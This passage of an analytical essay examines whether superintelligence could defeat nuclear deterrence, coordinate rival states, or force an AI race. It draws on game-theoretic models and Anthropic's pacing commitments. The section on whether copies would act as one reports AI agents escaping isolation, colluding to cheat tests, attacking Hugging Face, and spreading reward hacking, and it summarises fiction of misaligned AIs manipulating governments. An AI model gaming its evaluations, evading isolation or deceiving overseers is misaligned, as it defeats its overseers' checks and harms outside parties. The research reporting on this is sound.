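A disarming strike is difficult because the attacker has to hit everything at almost the same moment. Suppose a rival has 100 separate launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker will destroy all 100 only 37 per cent of the time. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99.9 per cent would raise the chance of complete success to about 90 per cent, but would still leave a one-in-ten risk that at least one launcher survived. A single surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

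The chances may not be independent, since a sensor that can find one submarine may find others of the same type. But one hidden flaw could spoil the whole attack, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success when thousands of untested steps all have to work.

The rival can also make its weapons harder to find by building decoys, choosing its submarines' routes at random, or hiding weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits. China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, and Russia could use Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines couldn't follow them. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors is mathematically intractable for any computer. This argument is weaker than the one about decoys, because proofs of intractability usually concern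 the hardest cases of a problem, and an attacker needs to solve only the case it faces.

### Missile defence and command

Aschenbrenner's evidence for better missile defence is Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of some 300 missiles, many of which were actually slow drones. That rate is excellent against ordinary warheads, but the three that got through would be catastrophic if they were nuclear. He expects robot factories to improve on it by building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

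Fearon replies that hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, that cheap decoys multiply the number of targets, and that a nuclear bomb can be delivered without a missile. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

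An attack on the command system would make the most direct use of AI's hacking skills. According to an essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, it is "certainly possible" that superintelligence would produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable enemy command systems. Fearon would protect these systems by separating them more strictly from other networks and by using printed tables of random codes alongside encryption. In an emergency, crews could set a missile's target before launch so that it needed no further instructions, though he admits this would be dangerous. He also points out that the disruption would be temporary, so the rival could still retaliate afterwards unless the attacker had used the interruption to destroy its weapons or overthrow its government.

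Fearon offers no defence against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems if that happened.

Fearon has the better argument if the rival has time to respond. The attacker must block every route by which a bomb could arrive, while the rival needs only one working route and can often prepare it with existing technology. But his claim covers only countries whose nuclear forces are well arranged to survive an attack, and rearranging them takes years. The attacker usually needs time too, because it has to manufacture new drones and interceptors. The dangerous exception is an improvement that needs no new hardware, such as software that suddenly finds submarines in data from sensors already in the sea, since a rival might not learn of it in time.

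Fearon's argument also assumes that the attacker cares about its cities. Almost any government would refuse a one-in-ten chance of losing several, but a misaligned AI might accept it if enough of its own data centres and power stations were likely to survive.

### Safety without victory

A country can be safe from conquest without being able to defeat its rivals. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a country so small and poor would have needed a powerful ally to be as secure.

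The country with the best AI is in the same position. If its nuclear forces can survive an attack, it can coexist with an armed rival without disarming it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades. The country in second place can do the same. This weakens the argument that a government must race because coming second would mean conquest. Nuclear deterrence doesn't protect either country from everything, since a threat to answer propaganda or a minor cyberattack with nuclear weapons is not very credible. Fearon is also more worried about AI helping individuals and small groups make biological weapons, and they may not care about retaliation.

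Forcing other countries to obey is much harder than staying safe from them. Fearon compares an intense conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the issue. Better AI might therefore help the leading country take disputed territory that matters little to its rival, but it would help much less in replacing the rival's government.

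Mateusz describes a similar halfway outcome, in which the United States could win a war against all its main rivals but only with sizable losses. It would have more bargaining power than before but couldn't dictate terms.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The others are protected only if one of the nine is willing to take risks for them, so a leader might gain authority over much of the world while a few armed states stayed outside it. The leader would be very powerful, but it wouldn't be a singleton in Bostrom's sense because it couldn't overrule those states.

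### War before the advantage exists

A government that expects to lose its ability to defend itself may prefer to fight while it still can. Fearon explained why in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival well later, but nothing will force it to keep the promise.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 15 in the fighting whoever won. Fighting now is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to either side. If one country expects its chance of winning to fall to 10 per cent, the most its rival would later concede to avoid a war is 10 + 15 = 25, so the declining country does better by fighting now. Both would be better off with a permanent split of 40 and 60, but the rising country can't commit to keeping it.

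Nuclear weapons usually prevent this kind of war by making the damage far greater than the value of what is in dispute. Superintelligence is unusual because a government might fear losing the nuclear deterrent itself. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if only the United States had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. A government that believed this would have a motive for the attacks that Katzke and Futerman fear and MAIM's supporters propose.

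The belief could prompt an attack even if it is false. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a government might feel compelled to strike first even on incomplete information. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and military contacts, but AI could change the military situation within weeks or months. Fearon considers a planned surprise attack unlikely, but like Rendall and colleagues, he sees a danger in a crisis where each side fears the other is about to strike.

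Countermeasures could calm these fears, but some would cause alarm themselves. More submarines and better-protected communications would not pose a new threat to anyone's cities. But a government that found a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its ports might not believe it was there only as a deterrent.

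## Whether a dominant system could make others cooperate

If a system gained power over everyone, including the nuclear powers, it could stop countries from doing things it opposed. Getting them to cooperate with one another is a separate task, and how much power that takes depends on why they aren't already cooperating.

### Two games

Two countries deciding whether to build a new weapon can face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and get 1 instead of 3. A coordinator can change this by fining any country that builds. The table gives the first country's payoffs.

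| First country's choice | Second holds back | Second builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build, no fine | 5 | 1 |
| Build, fine of 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Any fine above 2 makes holding back the best choice whatever the other country does. With a fine of 1.5, a country would still build if it expected the other to hold back. The coordinator needn't be stronger than both countries combined, as long as it can take away slightly more than a country gains by cheating.

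Some failures to cooperate can be fixed without a fine. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 5, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Each hunter prefers the stag if more than 60 per cent sure that the other will come. A trusted announcement that both will hunt the stag is enough, because neither gains by ignoring it.

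The trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* is a game of this kind, except that even a country that secretly plans to race is better off if its rival holds back. A country would therefore promise restraint whether or not it planned to race, so its rival learns little from the promise. A mediator that had inspected both countries' preparations could give each a credible report about the other. To do this, it would need access and a reputation for honesty, but not military force.

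### Detection, punishment and promises

Real coordinators miss some cheats and punish some innocent parties. Let p be the chance that a cheat pays the fine F, and q the chance that a country that complied pays it anyway. If the other country complies, cheating is worth 5 − pF and complying is worth 3 − qF, so complying is better only if

F × (p − q) > 2

A dominant system can make F enormous, but its power does much less to separate p from q, so it can get everyone to obey and still leave them worse off than before. For example, if p is 50 per cent and q is 40 per cent, the fine has to exceed 20. With a fine of 21, both countries comply, but each gets 3 − 8.4 = −5.4 on average, compared with 1 in the arms race.

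Raising p means finding out who is cheating, and countries dislike being inspected. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and that summer's treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to detect.

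Shulman and Armstrong (2011) expected AI to be even harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large special equipment. They thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch both throughout a country. Today's frontier models need data centres that are easy to see from the air, but outsiders still can't tell what the computers inside are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats this as a political problem as well as a technical one, since states may refuse an agreement if they can't check that others are keeping it.

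AI could also do some of the checking. The essay *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* suggests that a secure AI could act as an intermediary for information that rivals now consider too sensitive to share. An AI inspector might read a laboratory's training records and report only whether it had broken the rules. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, though, because one built by a rival could secretly send the records back to that rival.

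A dominant system acting as inspector would also make mistakes. Suppose one data centre in 1,000 is breaking the agreement, and the inspector catches 95 per cent of breaches but wrongly accuses 1 per cent of the innocent. For every 1,000 data centres it inspects, it will make about eleven accusations, about ten of them false. This is acceptable if each accusation leads to a second check, but dangerous if it leads straight to a missile strike.

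Punishment can also come too late. Shulman and Armstrong point out that a country might secretly complete an intelligence explosion and become strong enough to ignore any sanctions, which would reduce the treaty's fine to zero in practice. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers a similar problem in space, where colonies may be too far away for anyone to punish them in time. It proposes sending an enforcer with each colony to prevent violations on the spot. The equivalent on Earth would be an enforcer inside every large data centre, which is far more intrusive than seven inspections a year.

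Keeping q low depends mostly on whether countries believe the coordinator's promises. A country that disarms has to trust that the coordinator won't punish it anyway or change the terms once it is helpless. Supreme power makes the coordinator's threats credible but its promises hard to believe, because nobody can force it to keep them.

An AI might do better than a human ruler if others could inspect its goals and confirm that it couldn't break its word. This is one of the better reasons to hope that AI could coordinate where people have failed, but researchers can't yet reliably read a large model's goals from its weights. Rendall and colleagues also note that the ability to bind oneself would create opportunities for coercive diplomacy as well as cooperation. A government might, for example, bind itself to launch a ruinous attack unless its neighbours paid.

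### Knowing what others want

A coordinator that divides up water, land or computing power needs to know far more about what people want than one that only has to prevent nuclear tests. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather that knowledge. Much of it consists of facts about particular places and moments, such as a ship sailing half empty or an idle machine. Prices let people act on these facts without anyone knowing them all. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and its users buy less even if they never learn why.

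A superintelligence could overcome part of the problem Hayek described. With enough sensors, it could collect and process far more information than any planning ministry, and it could ask billions of people what they wanted. But people often discover what they want only by trying things and seeing what they cost. The economy would also contain other AIs, whose behavior would be harder to predict as they improved. Hayek's argument therefore still has some force against a system that commands everything, but much less against one that keeps the peace, enforces contracts and leaves the rest to markets.

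People also have reason to hide some of what they know. In his 1995 article on the causes of war, Fearon argued that states exaggerate their strength or resolve to get better terms, so rivals can't settle a dispute just by telling each other the truth. A cleverer mediator doesn't necessarily remove this problem. Suppose one country owns an island that another wants to buy. Each knows what the island is worth to itself but knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the island more, unless somebody else puts in money. The best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the owner's, and it achieves about 84 per cent of the possible gain.

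That limit applies equally to a human mediator and a superintelligent one. A superintelligence could get around it by discovering the true values some other way, perhaps through surveillance or very good lie detection, though the countries would have their own AIs to help hide them. It could also pay a subsidy or force both sides to take part. Both options require power as well as intelligence, and using force would take away the countries' right to walk away.

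### Agreement without conquest

Some writers expect coordination to come from negotiation rather than from one side's victory. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined the common claim that competition between governments would defeat any attempt to regulate advanced AI, as it had defeated efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and asked how far the comparison holds. In their later paper, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. A new nuclear power is a tolerable threat because existing ones can deter it and protect their allies, but an intelligence explosion could endanger every country through an accident or through one state's military dominance.

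Early AI might help enforce such an agreement. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that if early AI gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use their advantage to impose safety rules and "go slow" on the next steps. The enforcer needn't be superintelligent, but someone would still have to gain a decisive advantage first, so the plan is only partly an alternative to dominance.

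Bostrom's treaty among several AI powers would not require a single winner. In the interview that Velikovsky of Newcastle transcribes, Bostrom said that the hard part at present is setting up an agreement that binds everybody and that its members can trust not to become corrupt or develop its own agenda. He thought AI might provide new tools for this.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with several colleagues, includes one such tool. In one of its two endings, an American and a Chinese AI, both misaligned, talk their governments into a huge arms build-up. In 2029 the two AIs propose a way out, which is to design a successor together. This successor, Consensus-1, supposedly wants both countries to flourish, and each country replaces its old AI with it under international monitoring.

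An appendix explains why this could work between countries that don't trust each other. If engineers can align a superintelligence with a company's specification, they can align it with a treaty. The two countries gradually switch their machines to the new AI, and every machine that runs it will defend the agreement. If one country cheats when 30 per cent of its machines have switched, its other 70 per cent would have to fight that 30 per cent and all of its rival's machines. If the two countries started equal, that is 70 against 130.

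The protection is weaker when the two countries are unequal. A country with twice its rival's computing power would keep its advantage until a quarter of its own machines had changed over, so it would have to make the first part of the change alone. The method also assumes that engineers have already solved alignment. In the story they haven't solved it, and Consensus-1 is a real compromise between the two AIs that leaves people out.

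The follow-up scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, describes a less one-sided bargain among three AIs. Two misaligned systems have gained control of drones and biological weapons, but they put their own chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. An aligned American system would probably win a war against them, but it cares about the people a war would kill and they don't. This weakens its bargaining position, so it accepts a quarter of the resources of space and lets them have the rest.

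Enforcing that agreement is also slow and disruptive. The AIs design an enforcer that must run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only the enforcer. In the meantime, governments shut down roughly 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI and search for hidden data centres and laboratories. Both scenarios are fiction, so they are evidence only of what their writers consider plausible. They are still useful because they describe specific steps that general discussions of "AI-enabled treaties" leave out.

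*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a much narrower role for a superintelligence, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people from violence and theft and prevents anyone else from becoming strong enough to challenge it. The system would need supreme power to prevent such challenges, so its members would have to trust it as much as they would trust a system with many more duties.

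### Why weaker parties would accept

A weak country may accept almost any terms. If it has a one in ten chance of winning a war over something it values at 100, and would lose 15 from the fighting whether it won or not, then the expected value of fighting is −5 and it does better by surrendering everything. But a country that signs an agreement for this reason has no motive to comply when nobody is watching, and a strong motive to cheat if it gets the chance. A weaker country that can still hold out may refuse to sign if it expects the stronger side to control the new authority, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan.

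People consider an authority legitimate when they accept its right to decide, even if a decision goes against them. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler found that this belief was a better predictor of whether Chicago residents obeyed everyday laws than their fear of punishment. The belief depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities treated people fairly. This finding may not apply to governments, since a government may break a rule it considers fair if its survival is at stake. But governments act through officials, engineers and soldiers, who are more likely to report a secret project if they think the ban on it is just.

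This lets the coordinator govern with much less force. Suppose 100 laboratories want to cheat and the coordinator can investigate only ten of them. Each cheat has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, so the fine in the earlier game must be above 20. If only twenty want to cheat and their staff help identify them, the chance rises to a half and a fine above 4 is enough.

A system that had just won a race would have trouble gaining this kind of support. Bostrom expected support for a singleton to grow gradually if problems that only a singleton could solve became more pressing, or suddenly after a catastrophe. He noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations were both founded after world wars. But governments negotiated those institutions and could leave them. A superintelligence could consult people, explain its decisions and hear appeals. Letting people remove it as well would make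 it more legitimate, but it would then no longer be supreme.

### Whether copies would act as one

A global coordinator would probably run as many copies, which would have to coordinate with one another before they could coordinate anyone else. Copies can have opposed interests even when their goals are worded the same way. If each wants its own assignment to succeed, for example, two copies may compete for the same computer. Hoffman's assumption that agents with the same goals would coordinate easily may therefore not hold for them.

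In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to isolate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to learn how the test was scoring them.

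Nobody had told the agents to organise. One became a leading coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work on to still more agents. They invented signals for claiming a job or vetoing an action. Some risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments that would give the others information. Amodei called the group a "fanatically devoted collective".

Parts of METR's account are consistent with a more loosely coordinated group. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, and told at least one that it had already lost its chance of a good score, so some of the sacrifices were smaller than they seem. The agents duplicated work and got into conflicts, and by the end of the period METR studied they had not found a general way to fool the scoring program. Their interests were also unusually compatible, since one good trick would have helped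 them all. More than one model took part, so the incident isn't a clean test of how copies of one model cooperate. The records were also so large that METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, and it says these agents were often unreliable.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Although these agents were copies with identical weights, whether they followed the rules depended largely on what they had just read.

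The cheating also spread from neighbour to neighbour. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Honest agents could slow the spread by objecting. In one experiment with a single cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it if nobody objected, 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning. Although an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, about a third of the agents that saw them still cheated. They had little to lose, because honest code failed the faulty test too.

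Google DeepMind found a similar split in a group of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical problems, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). One agent discovered how to fool the system that checked the answers, and the trick spread through a shared library. The technology site tbreak reports that the group had solved 37 problems honestly, then cheated on the other 34 in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents protested, checked the false proofs or refused to take part, but they couldn't stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce the rules.

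Today's agents can therefore organise quickly without a human leader, but they form groups with leaders, recruits and dissenters rather than acting as one mind. A bad norm can spread through these groups as fast as a useful one. Training makes a large difference. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and tested only programming tasks, so the rates may be very different in other settings.

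A superintelligence might have much steadier goals than these models, or constantly compare its copies and correct any that drifted. It might also be better at hiding disagreements from the people supervising it. The experiments can't show whether any of this is true, but they undermine the assumption that identical software guarantees unity, and they give a reason to test copies in groups as well as one at a time. They provide little evidence about whether an AI could coordinate governments, which don't share its weights, training or tasks.

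### Peace without service

Even a system that met every requirement might not use its abilities for the people it governed. In the first game, a coordinator could make both countries hold back and then take 1.9 points from each. Each country would have 1.1 left, slightly more than the 1 it got from the arms race, so both would still prefer the coordinator to an arms race. The coordinator would keep 3.8 of the 4 points that cooperation created. It could take more if the countries had no way to leave.

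A dominant system might not keep the peace. In an endnote to *Superintelligence*, which Velikovsky of Newcastle quotes, Bostrom wrote that a singleton could choose to allow a lot of conflict at lower levels. A system that aimed only to protect itself might suppress any war that threatened its data centres and ignore the rest.

A dominant system could produce good results for years without being aligned. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 cures most diseases, ends poverty and brings unprecedented stability, and most people conclude that engineers have solved alignment. It helps people so that they won't resist while it builds its own factories and robots. By mid-2030 it no longer needs their permission for anything, and it kills them because they are in the way.

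## Whether states and companies are forced to race

If Aschenbrenner is right that rivals could not keep an agreement to hold back on AI, a country can avoid living under someone else's superintelligence only by building its own first. Several researchers have used game theory to work out when he would be right, and in 2026 the leading AI companies began making promises that provide a first, rather weak test of his claim.

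### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

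A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters. If µ is small, a weak team can easily make up for its lack of skill by cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose the same level of safety, s, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, and each extra win is worth s to it, because s is the chance that its AI works. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one point more likely to fail, which lowers its average payoff by half a point. The gain and the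 loss balance at s = 0.5, so both teams settle there and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Both would be better off with complete safety, since each would still have an even chance of winning and the AI would always work. But complete safety isn't stable, because either team could gain by reducing its own safety.

With n teams, this level of safety is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If each team learns its own capability but not the others', the weak teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level is Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At any higher level, the second team would find it worthwhile to take more risk and overtake it. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the winner's safety level is 0.1, and disaster is 90 per cent likely.

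The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and so does a technology in which skill matters more than risk-taking. Extra teams usually increase the risk, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to make its AI safe. But extra teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against a large field.

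Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know least about their own and each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's leading developers publish their scores on the same benchmarks and sometimes release rival models within days of each other, which is closer to the last column of the table.

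However, the teams in this model can't make agreements, and each side of an agreement needs information to know that the other is keeping it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Inspectors who reported only whether a developer had kept its promises could partly solve this. The model also assumes that every team takes part, so it shows how competition reduces safety among teams that are already racing, but not whether they had to race.

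### When a moratorium serves self-interest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Critics replied that no country could risk stopping. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that shortly after the call, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

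*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests the critics' claim with a model of two states that can each race or pause. (Anthony Aguirre, who co-wrote it, works at the institute that called for the ban.) A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 if the loser does as well as the winner to 1 if the winner takes everything. Both states get −C if the winner loses control of its superintelligence. C can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than any defeat. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

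When both states make the same choice, the one with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where σ is technological uncertainty. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). If σ is 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, so an evenly matched state that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time.

If two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect about 0.695 − 0.123C, so it gains by doing so only if C is below 1.6. If its rival is racing, a state can expect 0.425 − 0.15C from racing and 0.182 − 0.123C from pausing, so it does better to race until C reaches 8.9. Self-interest therefore leads both states to race when C is below 1.6 and to pause when C is above 8.9. Between those values, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, and which one happens depends on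 what each state expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a trust dilemma with the same structure.

Roussel and colleagues also find cases where one state is far enough ahead to pause while the other races. With a lead of 0.3 in the same example, the leader pauses whatever its rival does and still wins 82 per cent of the time. The follower keeps racing unless C is above 3.9, because taking risks is its only real chance of winning.

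### The assumption that matters most

W and C affect these decisions only through the ratio (1 + C)/W. This is how much a state would lose in a catastrophe, compared with how much it would lose if its rival won safely. The same ratio in *Racing to the Precipice* is 1/e. For evenly matched states, the ratio has to reach these levels before they pause:

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable | A state pauses even if its rival races |
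|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, σ = 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| 15% risk, σ = 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 5% risk, same gain in speed, σ = 0.1 | 7.8 | 33 |

The risk and the uncertainty both matter, but people disagree far more about the ratio. A leader who considers human extinction and life under a rival's rule equally bad has a ratio of 1 and races in every row, while one who considers extinction a hundred times worse pauses in every row. The ratio also depends on how much the winner gains. If W is only 0.2, the ratio is at least 5 even when C is zero, so a mutual pause is stable at a 15 per cent risk. Believing that the first superintelligence will rule everyone therefore contributes a lot to the race, unless the believer also thinks that losing control of it would be much worse than being ruled.

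The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often about 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes roughly as bad as extinction. These surveys asked about AI in general, so they don't measure how much risk racing adds. In the formulas, the 15 per cent also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. The last row of the table separates speed from risk, because a state might gain a lot of speed for a small extra risk.

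The word "moratorium" is also a little misleading, because when both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. That is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. If slow development still carried a 5 per cent risk, pausing would be less attractive than the formulas suggest. σ works more like luck, which makes cutting corners less useful, than like uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues describe it as the latter, but in their model somebody always builds superintelligence.

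Some writers argue that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume, because fear of losing control is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but it is mostly about Western opinion, and a mutual pause would also depend on how the Chinese leadership judges the risk.

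### Sabotage and a lead that only grows

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modeled the United States and China as players in a game who can sabotage each other. In the first version, they would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. Root then added "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might provide, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of striking first, and each addition made the situation less stable. The effect of repeated play is unexpected, because it often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. That threat is weaker if a breakthrough might mean there is no next round.

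Cooperation became possible only when Root included dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. Hendrycks and the other supporters of MAIM hope the threat of sabotage will keep the peace, but in Root's first model sabotage actually happens, and both sides are stuck with that bad outcome.

Another RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, models each state as weighing the perceived benefit of being first against perceived risks, which include war between great powers and new weapons in the hands of amateurs. Because the choice depends on perceptions, an alarming accident or a convincing safety test could change it even if the technology stayed the same.

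*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al.) is more pessimistic. It assumes that access to the best AI overwhelmingly determines what happens between states, and that once AI has automated most of the important bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage "can only grow". In the moratorium model, this means that W is close to 1 and Δ rises over time, so a follower's chance of winning shrinks the longer it waits. If progress instead levelled off near some limit, as Ord suggests it might, followers would catch up and waiting would be less dangerous. The paper also starts from a world without international coordination to prevent dangerous AI, so its results don't show that states would fail to agree.

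### What Anthropic has held back

Anthropic has announced more restraint than its competitors. In June 2026 it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely based on the agreements that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. He believed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

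In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, which makes promises easier to check but doesn't slow the company down.

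The slowdown came in November. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI improves itself, and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable.

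The 14-day wait delays Anthropic's research only slightly. Suppose a new model would make research 20 per cent faster than the old one did. In 14 days with the old model, the company does work that would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, so it loses a little over two days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would delay research by 10 to 15 days. He says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

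The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice. Amodei calls it "very substantial in a race" between American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart, and by mid-November OpenAI's best public model was about level with Anthropic's. The delay moves the start of pretraining from November to January, and Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if the safety and security work isn't ready. But the public evidence for this is his own account, and outsiders can't tell how soon Anthropic would otherwise have been ready.

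Some critics think Anthropic is the wrong company to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic races toward superintelligence to lead by example, and that this pushes others to race too.

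Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that it also gives Anthropic more influence. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If so, restraint can make up for its disadvantages by attracting staff, a benefit that the models of the race leave out. Mowshowitz replies that the method would also work from second place, as Amodei concedes, though less powerfully.

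### What rivals have promised one another

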